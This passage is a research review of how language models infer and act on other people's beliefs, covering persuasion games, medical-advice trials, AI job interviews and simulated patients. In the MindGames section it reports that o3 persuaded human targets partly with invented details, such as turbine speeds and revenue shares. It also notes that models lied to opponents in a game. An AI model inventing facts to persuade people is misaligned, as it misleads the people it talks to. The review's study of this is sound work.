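These explanations imply different results. If the capacity is missing, reminders should not help, and the model should also answer unfamiliar questions about beliefs incorrectly. If the model has the capacity but fails to use it, a suitable reminder should be enough. If the belief is not connected to the choice of action, the model should choose badly even when the correct belief is written out for it.

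Before asking whether Mary would pay, Gu and colleagues reminded each model of its own answer to the question about awareness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behaviour rose from 67% to 97%, and its score on judgement from 25% to 84%. This is consistent with the model having an ability that it does not use unprompted. But GPT-4o reached only 42% on judgement and Llama-3.1-405B only 26%, both still below chance, even though the awareness answers they were shown were nearly always correct.

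A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state helped much less than the reminder, raising Claude's score on behaviour by only 2 percentage points. Perhaps the model has to be prompted with the specific question. *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory of Mind*, an early study with GPT-4 and PaLM 2, also found that the main difficulty was recognising, without being asked, which inference about someone's mind the situation calls for. In conversation, such prompting can be made a regular step. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind*, had models write down the speakers' mental states between turns of a dialogue, and the models then achieved their goals more effectively.

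There is also evidence that language models can have information about another agent but fail to act on it. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) reports that the small model GPT-4o-mini could not choose suitable actions even when it was told explicitly what the agents in a simulated situation believed. In Riemer and colleagues' experiment, LLAMA-3 could predict its opponent's next move but still often failed to play the winning reply. However, a weak model may have trouble using any information in a long prompt, not just information about another mind.

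*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) did the most to separate the explanations. In its text game, characters put objects into containers, swap them around, and walk in and out of a room. At the end, one character must name what is in a certain container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the model may tell someone what a container holds, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, so the best move is to inform a teammate who has a false belief and say nothing to one who is already right.

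Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose an action without writing anything first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones did about as well as people at tracking what others knew, although the human group had only ten people, whom Ackerman recruited through AI alignment chat channels. The models typically erred by telling too much, for instance by informing a teammate who already had the right answer.

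Ackerman then varied the task for models that had been at least partly successful. In the original game, these models chose correctly 64% of the time when they had to distinguish a teammate's true belief from a false one. When he replaced the story with a list of who knew what, they chose correctly 97% of the time. When he kept the story and asked them in words what the teammate falsely believed, they were right almost every time. So they could work out the belief from the story and act on a belief once it was written down, but they often failed when they had to do both in a single step.

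This makes it unlikely that these models lack the capacity, at least for simple beliefs about where things are, but the other two explanations remain possible. The model may infer the teammate's belief only when asked about it. Or it may infer the belief every time, but in a form it cannot use to choose an action, which is closer to Ackerman's own reading.

According to van Duijn and colleagues, the decisive experiment would be to change a model's belief during play and see whether its actions change. Researchers can sometimes find the pattern of activity in a network that corresponds to a belief and alter it directly. Suppose a model expects its opponent to play Rock and is about to play Paper. If researchers change the expectation to Scissors and the model switches to Rock, its belief controls its action. If it still plays Paper, the belief and the action are not connected. If the pattern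 appears only after someone asks about the opponent, the model can form the belief but doesn't do so unprompted. Failing to find any pattern would be weaker evidence, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong place.

### Reasoning before acting

Most leading models can now write out their reasoning before they act, so they can state the other agent's beliefs first. Reasoning this way greatly improved models' performance in Ackerman's game. Even older models then did well at judging what others knew, and the best were nearly perfect. The biggest improvement was in holding back information that a teammate did not need or an opponent could use.

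Reasoning also helped the models recognise when they lacked information. If a model's character has left the room, somebody may have swapped the objects since, so the model should ask. Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at this, but several recent ones matched the human players when they could reason first. Someone dealing with a roofer needs the same ability, because they have to notice that they don't know something before they can ask about it.

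*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes how a model goes from predicting its opponent to choosing an action. The model played repeated games against programs with different strategies, such as always cooperating, moving at random, or cooperating until the first betrayal and then never again. It formed a prediction about which kind of opponent it faced only as it reasoned, and the reasoning helped turn that prediction into an action, whether or not the prediction was correct.

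The exception was tit-for-tat, a strategy of copying the other player's last move. Against it, a reading taken before the model did any reasoning was more accurate than one taken afterwards. This is possibly because, until someone betrays it, a tit-for-tat player behaves exactly like one who always cooperates, so a model that reasons to a firm conclusion may reach the wrong one.

Reasoning does not help if it leaves out the other person's point of view. In one of Gu and colleagues' stories, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would worry about safety and alert animal control, although the neighbour could not have known about the snake. Across all the stories, thinking step by step raised GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour from 50% to 63%, while reminding it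 of its own answer about what the person was aware of raised the score to 83%. In Riemer and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning halved LLAMA-3's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors but nearly doubled it in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same thing and disagree about which.

Yadav and colleagues gave one model's reasoning to another. Mistral 24B got 6% of the counselling continuations right on its own and 60% after reading Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, but only 7% after reading GPT-5's. They conclude that Gemini's social reasoning can be transferred. Although they had masked explicit references to the answer options, the text still showed Gemini ruling options out one by one, so Mistral may have just copied Gemini's conclusion. If so, GPT-5's reasoning would not have helped, because GPT-5 was usually wrong.

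### Acting well without predicting well

Riemer and colleagues found the opposite gap in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason. Against an opponent that always made the same move in Rock, Paper, Scissors, the model's regret was 0.074 per round, slightly better than that of the simple learning program. But it predicted the opponent's moves correctly only 64% of the time. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been 0.544.

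A player who notices that Paper keeps winning can keep playing it without thinking about the opponent. A business can likewise keep using whichever advertisement sells best without knowing why it works. The separate question about the opponent's next move may also have been awkward for a model trained mainly to solve problems, so the 64% may understate what it could predict.

Success of this kind may not carry over to a different opponent. Against a tit-for-tat player in Rock, Paper, Scissors, the same model's regret rose to 0.906. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicted 89% of a tit-for-tat player's moves but had a regret of 4.789 per round, compared with 0.248 for the simple learning program. The same model can thus act better than it predicts in one game and do the reverse in another, so neither score can replace the other.

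A model that does poorly on belief questions may therefore still be persuasive, since it may have learned which arguments work on most people.

### Games and people

The obvious objection to all these tests of action is that the other players are not people. One opponent plays Rock 100 times in a row, which no one does outside a laboratory. The rules are also fixed, the payoffs are usually in the prompt, and the model learns its result after each round. The landlord's model has none of these advantages when dealing with the roofer.

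People can also be easier to deal with than programs. A human teammate who hadn't heard which cabinet to use would probably ask, which would prevent many of the failures in the simulated house. But people also notice when someone is exploiting them, and may change their behaviour or leave. Riemer and colleagues chose simple programs as opponents because models that play against each other tend to produce familiar kinds of exchanges. This makes their results easy to interpret, but it is unclear how far they apply to an opponent who also reasons about the other player.

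Regret can also be a poor measure of how people want a model to act. Against a partner who always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model achieves zero regret by betraying the partner every time. A model that keeps cooperating scores badly, perhaps only because its developers trained it to be considerate. Riemer and colleagues included other games partly to rule this out, and kindness can't explain losing to someone who always plays Rock in Rock, Paper, Scissors. But in Ackerman's game, where lying to an opponent can bring a net gain, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones, which Ackerman suggests may be an effect of character training. The three explanations leave out the possibility that a model fails to choose the most effective action because of how its developers trained it to behave.

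Nobody can calculate regret with a real person, because that would require knowing what the best possible conversation would have achieved. Riemer and colleagues suggest adding up the rewards instead, which ranks players in the same order. For the landlord, that could mean comparing how many repairs get done on time, and at what price, when different models make the calls.

A person can also take over the step where the models fail. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is sufficient when a model only supplies insight and somebody else decides. The landlord could ask the model what the roofer is likely to do, then make the phone call without it.

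## Persuading someone whose beliefs and goals are hidden

If the landlord leaves the phone call to the language model after all, the model isn't told what the roofer believes or wants. It has to find out whether he has heard that the leak is getting worse, and whether he cares more about prompt payment than about being recommended to other landlords, and then decide what to tell him. This requires planning theory of mind, which includes a causal model of the other person.

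*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) contrasts this ability with less demanding alternatives, such as predicting people statistically or repeating whatever got the right reaction before. *How to Change a Mind* (Wu, Schulz and Saxe, 2024) explains that getting a person to act requires supplying both the relevant belief and the relevant desire, but removing either is enough to prevent the act. Only a causal model would lead a persuader to expect this difference. The roofer will come only if he wants the money and believes he will get it, so a rival customer can keep him away by undermining either one.

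In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with a persuasion game called MindGames. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could not win when it had to find out what a strictly logical target knew and wanted, yet it persuaded human targets at least as well as people did.

### The game

A persuader and a target chat about three proposals, A, B and C. In one scenario the proposals concern AI policy, and in another, whether a school should stop serving meat. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three attributes, which in the AI scenario are safety and control, development speed, and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the target knows only five.

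The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and scores each proposal by adding up what it knows:

score(*p*) = Σ *v*ₐ · *u*ₚₐ, summed over the attributes *a*

Here *v*ₐ is 1 if the target likes attribute *a*, −1 if the target dislikes it, and 0 if the target is indifferent. *u*ₚₐ is 1 if proposal *p* raises the attribute, −1 if it lowers the attribute, and 0 if it has no effect or the target doesn't know its effect.

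In the paper's example, the persuader wants A, the target starts out preferring C, and the target likes all three attributes. Suppose that the facts it already knows are worth 1 point to C and nothing to A or B. The scores then change as follows:

| What the persuader discloses | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases development speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
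| C decreases safety and control | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B increases both speed and public trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Praising A only produces a tie, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice. Adding the bad news about C wins the game. If the persuader then also discloses the facts about B, it loses. Moore and colleagues used software to give every game this structure, so that the persuader could not win by disclosing nothing or by disclosing everything.

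The two facts the persuader needs to win depend on what the target knows and likes. The persuader sees this information on the screen in the revealed condition and can win with a single message, but has to ask the target for it in the hidden condition.

### A target that answers only what it is asked

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It believed every fact it was told, and rhetoric had no effect on it. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. GPT-4o classified each incoming message as disclosing facts, asking about the bot's knowledge or preferences, or neither, and the bot sent a scripted reply.

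o3 played about 200 games in each condition. The comparison games, by 124 people, came from the group's earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), so the two papers do not provide independent evidence about people. In the hidden condition, o3 won 6% of its games and people won 29%. In the revealed condition, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. Both differences between o3 and people were statistically significant.

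The 6% was no better than chance. Of the nine facts, two are needed to win, two spoil the result and five don't matter. A persuader who discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of choosing both necessary facts from the rest. The result peaks at 7.5% when *n* = 6. o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per hidden game, so it won about as often as someone choosing that many facts at random.

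The model asked 4.7 questions per hidden game, compared with 6.1 for people, but people disclosed only 2.5 facts. The order of asking and disclosing also matters, because a persuader can't take a fact back. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's older model o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, but the models' success rate didn't improve with further messages.

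In one game it lost, for example, o3 opened by saying that its proposal would speed up AI development and raise public trust. It didn't ask how the bot felt about these effects until its fourth message, and the bot disliked both. o3 then argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner. This had no effect because the bot responds only to facts about the proposals.

The human result is less impressive than the comparison with o3 suggests. Some people won every game they played and others won none. People did no better when they could see the target's knowledge and preferences, perhaps because a player may have to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. So 29% is probably a poor estimate of how well people can work out what somebody else wants.

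### People as targets

In the second experiment, people took the bot's place. They received the same partial information and an assigned set of likes and dislikes, and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, targets answered a survey beforehand and kept their own values, so a persuader could also try to change what they cared about. In the revealed condition, persuaders saw the target's survey answers.

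Moore and colleagues obtained these results, with about 200 games behind each success rate against the bot and the number of games in brackets for human targets:

| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed | Questions per hidden game | Facts disclosed per hidden game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Person, assigned values | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) | 0.4 | 4.4 |
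| Person, assigned values | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Person, own values | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Person, own values | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) | 1.3 | 2.6 |

In the hidden condition, o3 did slightly better than human persuaders in both experiments, but neither difference was significant. In the revealed condition, o3 did significantly better in both, although the difference in the third experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051).

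The samples are small (the 94% is 17 of 18 games) because Moore and colleagues excluded many games. They dropped games in which the target's choice before the chat was not the best one given the target's own values and information. This removed 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third, in addition to the 47 and 52 that players didn't finish. They had planned 200 games per condition and lowered the goal to 100 when too many participants dropped out, but no condition reached 100.

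Some conclusions depend on the exclusions. If the excluded games are restored, o3's improvement from 43% to 94% when it could see the target's survey answers is no longer significant, but its lead over people in the hidden condition of the third experiment becomes significant. Neither analysis is clearly better, since some of the excluded targets may have favoured the persuader's proposal before the chat began. The safest conclusion is that o3 was at least as persuasive as the human persuaders, who were recruited from an online platform and were not professionals.

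### Persuading people without modelling them

o3 asked human targets about one question in every two hidden games and still won about half of them. To find out how, Moore and colleagues took the facts that each persuader had disclosed and calculated what the bot would have chosen. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of the games. Human persuaders won 34% and would also have won only 2% against the bot. Most of the successes therefore didn't come from finding the two facts that mattered to the target.

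Part of the gap arises because the bot kept its earlier choice when two proposals tied, whereas a person could switch to please the persuader without accepting a worse proposal. In the experiment with assigned values, people chose the same proposal as the bot would have in 61% of games and one that looked equally good in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, the person's choice was better, judged by all nine facts, so the persuaders did not win by getting people to choose badly.

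Human targets also volunteered information, so persuaders had less need to ask for it. A target might say, "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?", revealing a preference that the bot would not have volunteered. Human targets disclosed about as much as the bot had, although persuaders asked them far fewer questions. Similarly, if a roofer complains unprompted about his supplier, a model doesn't need to ask him about the problem.

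That can't be the whole explanation, because a persuader who used the volunteered information to pick the right facts would have won over the bot as well. The printed conversations suggest that made-up details could also have moved people. In a game about ocean energy, o3 told a target that the turbines would turn at under five revolutions a minute and that 2% of revenue would go to town budgets. The game only specifies whether each proposal raises or lowers an attribute, so o3 invented both details. The target found the case convincing, but the bot would have ignored it.

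Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding conversations with information. Their analysis gives this little support, because the number of different game facts a persuader disclosed did not predict success in either experiment with people. In the experiment with assigned values, longer messages were even associated with less success after controlling for the type of persuader. But the count of game facts leaves out invented details. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, would include them.

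Success with people therefore doesn't show whether o3 understood them, since a persuader can win without a correct picture of the target. Human persuaders also relied on facts that would hardly ever have moved the bot, but this doesn't mean people lack a planning theory of mind. They had shown with the bot that they could ask and plan when they had to, and mostly didn't bother with cooperative targets. The case against o3 rests on the hidden games with the bot, where it failed to ask and plan even though it had to.

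### Other explanations for the failure with the bot

Moore and colleagues interpret that failure as a difference in style between people, who understand mental states as causes of behaviour, and o3, which relies on associations between situations and what people tend to do. They list other explanations. The most serious is that o3 has trouble with any task that requires gathering information over several steps, whether or not the task involves another mind.

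The 2025 study contains some evidence for this. The researchers changed the hidden condition in several ways, with 20 games for each version. o1-preview, which normally won about 20% of games, won 60% after reading an example of a successful game and 80% when it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing. A model with no grasp of why other people's beliefs matter should not improve this much from a change of format. A hint that it might want to ask questions led it to ask more but not to win more. The paper also reports no improvement when the other player was described as an automated system and words such as "think" and "believe" were avoided, as one would expect if the difficulty isn't specific to minds.

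In some versions of the game, GPT-4o and two Llama models asked about everything the target knew and liked, in up to 100% of games, but won no more often. They apparently couldn't use the answers, whereas o1-preview could use them but seldom asked for them all.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, found a similar weakness in logic problems that don't involve anyone's mental states. Each problem was missing one or more facts, and the models could request one fact at a time. The models almost always noticed that something was missing, but when two facts were, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the right pair in more than 40% of the problems, and models often stopped asking too early. When the researchers supplied the missing facts, the models solved the problems. This closely resembles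 o3's results, since o3 did well when it could see the target's mental states and poorly when it had to ask about them. A general weakness at gathering information is therefore at least as plausible as a weakness specific to minds. The result is the same for the landlord, but a general weakness may be easier to fix, for example by making the model list what it still needs to know before it argues.

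Another possibility is that the bot was unnaturally uncooperative. People normally volunteer what is relevant, and language models learn from conversations in which they do. A model might therefore take the bot's silence to mean that there was nothing more to learn. But the bot did offer to answer questions about what it knew or liked, in its stock reply to a message without facts or questions. People also did considerably better with the same bot, and some real people are just as guarded, such as a buyer who won't reveal his budget.

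Classifier errors are the least likely explanation. A human rater checked 74 messages and agreed with GPT-4o on 89% of the disclosure labels and 95% of the question labels. GPT-4o missed 8 of 34 messages that disclosed something and 3 of 17 that asked something. A missed question would leave the persuader without an answer, but o3 could ask again, and it won 65% of the revealed games with the same classifier. The calculation of what the bot would have chosen is more sensitive to these errors, because it fails if the classifier misses either of the two winning facts. But a classifier that misses about a quarter of disclosures would catch both facts more than half the time, so its errors could not reduce 51% to 2%.

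### Models newer than o3

o3 dates from April 2025, and there appears to be no published repeat of MindGames with a later model. Newer models do very well on stories about false beliefs. GPT-5 and Claude answered every Sally-Anne question correctly in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). But these tests hand the model all the information it needs, as the revealed condition does, and o3 was already good at that.

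In the closest later experiment, by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. It completed about 80% of the tasks, and planning was no harder for it than answering questions. In 74 of the false-belief tasks, it produced the required beliefs but failed the matching questions, and in 62 it did the reverse. These results count against the idea that language models in general can't plan with beliefs. However, the characters did whatever GPT-5 told them, and their beliefs depended only on what it had let them see, so it never had to ask them anything.

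GPT-5 can also use an opponent's moves to infer how deeply the opponent is reasoning. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), it played a version of Rock, Paper, Scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about their opponent. It adjusted its own depth of reasoning to match and outperformed the human players. But it received a result after every round, whereas a persuader doesn't get one until the conversation is over.

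Knowing what the other side wants may also be less useful in a negotiation than in MindGames, where the proposals are fixed and the persuader has nothing to concede. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model, negotiate the sale of a car. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one than when neither knew the other's priorities. The seller identified the buyer's priorities correctly but often accommodated them without getting enough in return.

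Huang and colleagues' logic problems remain the best evidence on whether newer models have learned to ask questions. They tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, among other models, and OpenAI and Google have both released stronger ones since. It would be easy to run the hidden condition with a current model, because the bot requires no human participants and Moore and colleagues have published their code.

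## Drawing out information from patients and job applicants

The bot in MindGames could state everything it knew and liked if the persuader asked. People often can't do this, because they don't know which facts matter. Someone with a terrible headache may describe the pain but not how suddenly it began, which could be what a doctor most needs to know. Two large randomised studies tested language models in conversations that depend on such information. The models did badly with people seeking medical advice but well with job applicants.

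### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they had fallen ill at home. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions.

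When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, compared with about 43% for people, whether or not they used a model. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

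Much of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67% and Command R+ in 73%, all well below their rates when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. One user asked about what turned out to be gallstones without saying where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

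Two people given the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as inconsistency. A doctor would probably have asked the first person how quickly the headache came on.

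The rest of the loss came after the model had made its suggestions. In about half of the conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct. Users were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

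The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition. This favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also playing a role for £2.25, and someone who is really in pain might describe it more fully. Neither problem explains why the control group, which did the same task for the same pay, did better.

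The study measures how much the models helped people, not how well they persuaded them. The users wanted the right answer, and nobody had told the models to win them over. But a persuader also has to find out what the other person knows and communicate a conclusion, and these models often failed at both, even with willing users. Their answers to the full scenarios show that they had the medical knowledge. All three models are long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether their users would benefit.

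### Simulated patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues checked whether this would have revealed the problem. They had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, instructing it to act as if it had no medical knowledge and to describe the symptoms in plain words. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores, and their scores for choosing a course of action were only weakly related.

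Even when GPT-4o is told to have no medical knowledge, it probably still recognises which details of a case matter and which suggestion fits them. It also behaves much the same way each time. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The human users varied more. Some asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back a symptom on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

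Scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well users would do. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from a standard set of medical licensing questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

### Details that arrive one at a time

Even a patient who eventually mentions everything may do so over several messages, and models handle this worse than they handle a complete description. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks such as writing code or solving a sum and split each one into pieces. In one of them, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt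 every 15 minutes. Across 15 models, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces. (The paper's summary gives the average drop as 39%, which is larger than these two figures imply.)

The models tended to answer too early. They guessed at missing details, then stuck to their first answer when the real details arrived. Laban and colleagues measured aptitude, which is how well a model does in its best attempts at a task, and unreliability, which is the gap between its best and worst attempts. *SeDT* (2026) summarises the results as a 16% fall in aptitude and a 112% rise in unreliability. The models could still solve most of the problems, but much less dependably.

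The weakness persisted in later models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested GPT-5.2 on four of the tasks. It averaged about 91% when given full instructions and 48.5% when given them in pieces. They argue that the model lacks information about what this user means, so it falls back on what an average user would mean, and that larger models or better training alone can't fix this. When a second model rewrote the user's messages as one clear instruction, GPT-5.2's average rose to 72.6%.

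That argument doesn't fit the test very well, because the user may have supplied every detail by the last message. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, also showed that training can remove most of the problem. They first taught small open models to wait or ask when details were missing. This made the models too reluctant to answer, so a second stage trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have if all the details had come in a single message. On school mathematics problems, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Each model learned from its own answers, so the skill it had lacked was apparently how to conduct a conversation. It is unclear whether that skill would carry over to conversations with worried patients.

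All three groups used simulated users, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Laban and colleagues think losses with real users are probably larger, because their simulated user stays on topic and has all the information the model needs. Liu and colleagues point out that this simulated user also never objects when the model assumes something false, whereas a real user might.

### Job interviews

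Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI voice agent as a job interviewer. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service workers in the Philippines for American and European companies. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the AI agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

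Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. The August 2025 version of the paper reports offer rates of 9.73% for the 40,103 applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% for the 13,557 assigned to a recruiter, a difference of about one offer per hundred applicants. Those assigned to the AI were also more likely to start work (6.62% against 5.63%) and to still be there a month later (5.42% against 4.62%). Of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality.

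Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's advantage to its collecting more of the information that matters for hiring. Recruiters and the AI used the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics, such as the applicant's work experience, career goals and willingness to commute, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI covered 6.78 topics on average and recruiters covered 5.53. The 2026 version calls the AI's advantage "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews are more consistent than those of many different recruiters, but it still responds to what each applicant says. When recruiters conduct the interviews, differences in their habits add noise to the information the firm uses to make its decisions.

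The transcripts support this account only in part. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in about 7%. An interview that ends early covers fewer topics, so some of the difference may come from recruiters saving time on people they were not going to hire. The number of topics no longer predicted offers once Jabarian and Henkel controlled for test scores and other factors, but a measure of whether the interview was complete still did.

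Offers might also have risen because recruiters, who knew who had conducted each interview, judged the AI's interviews differently. They gave higher scores to applicants the AI had interviewed, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. But if they had simply become more lenient, their hires should have been less suitable. Of the applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by the AI were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of those interviewed by a recruiter, and the 2026 version reports no decline in productivity.

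In the 2025 version, the AI voice agent broke down in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. Applicants also found it less natural than a recruiter, but they were about equally willing to recommend the firm, and 78% of those who had a choice chose the AI. The comparison of offers counts everyone assigned to each group, including applicants whose AI interviews broke down, and the AI still came out ahead.

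Surveys provide weaker evidence of the same kind. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) reports that a chatbot drew more detailed and informative answers to open questions in web surveys but made the respondents' experience slightly worse.

### Why the results differ

Bean and colleagues compared models with a web search, while Jabarian and Henkel compared an AI with human interviewers who had the same guide. No doctor interviewed the people in the medical study, so it can't show whether a professional would have drawn more information out of them. The two studies also used different models, and the final judgement was made by an untrained member of the public in the medical study but by a trained recruiter in the hiring study.

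Even so, the hiring agent would have had an advantage because it led the conversation, whereas the medical models mostly left users to decide what to tell them. A doctor who only answered patients' questions would also miss a lot. Language models usually answer questions rather than ask them, and o3 likewise asked its human targets in MindGames very few.

The recruitment firm also knew in advance which topics to cover and used the same list for every applicant, whereas with a patient, each answer determines the next question. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, his university's summary of the experiment, Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited for now to structured jobs that attract many applicants. A list of topics doesn't guarantee a good interview. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that a fluent conversation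 can still include irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job.

Job applicants have a good reason to answer fully, and most people know roughly what an interviewer wants to hear about. Patients may want to be equally open but not realise that a detail is worth mentioning. Other people, such as debtors, have a reason to say as little as possible. AI agents that call debtors have less success than human collectors.

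People convey some information without putting it into words. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) found that voice systems often behave as if they had only a transcript. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, describes one of the paper's examples, in which GPT Realtime 2 ended a call with an emergency caller who was crying but insisted that everything was fine. The systems could mostly recognise distress when asked about it, so this is another case of a model failing to act on what it can state. The problem matters less for factual questions, such as whether a job applicant can work nights.

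The landlord's call to the roofer falls between these cases. The model can lead the conversation and prepare a list that covers the date, the price and whether the materials have arrived. But if the roofer is staying away because he fell out with the landlord's last tenant, the list won't cover that, and he may not bring it up.

### Newer models in the doctor's role

In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let the model lead a medical conversation without a list of topics. They built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 people. The model asks one question at a time, up to a limit, then summarises the case, makes a diagnosis and proposes treatment. A second AI looks for failures that doctors defined beforehand, and each failure lowers the score on one of eight dimensions. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall average of the 12 models.

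| What the score assesses (out of 5) | GPT-5.5 | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning skill, such as not repeating questions | 4.99 | 4.43–4.99 |
| Coverage of the necessary information | 2.48 | 2.08–3.02 |
| Handling of vague or uncertain answers | 3.22 | 2.57–3.32 |
| Ethical and professional conduct, including empathy | 4.59 | 4.38–4.93 |
| Clarity of explanations | 4.46 | 3.80–4.72 |
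| Putting the information together | 4.21 | 3.19–4.21 |
| Diagnosis and the reasoning behind it | 3.55 | 2.63–3.55 |
| Safety and justification of medication | 3.53 | 3.13–3.78 |

GPT-5.5 almost never repeated itself, but it failed to ask about past medical history in 93% of consultations and left uncertain answers unresolved in 90%. Leading the conversation was evidently not enough to make it thorough. The failure to ask about medical history looks easy to fix with a guide like the recruiters', since that question belongs on any doctor's list, but no one can list in advance which answers will be vague.

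The effect of the omissions on diagnosis is less clear. When Niu and colleagues looked only at consultations that had produced enough information, GPT-5.5's diagnosis score rose from 3.55 to 3.81, which leaves most of the shortfall unexplained. Across all cases, scores on different dimensions were almost unrelated. With a limited number of questions, a model may also do better by asking about the present illness than by working through the patient's history.

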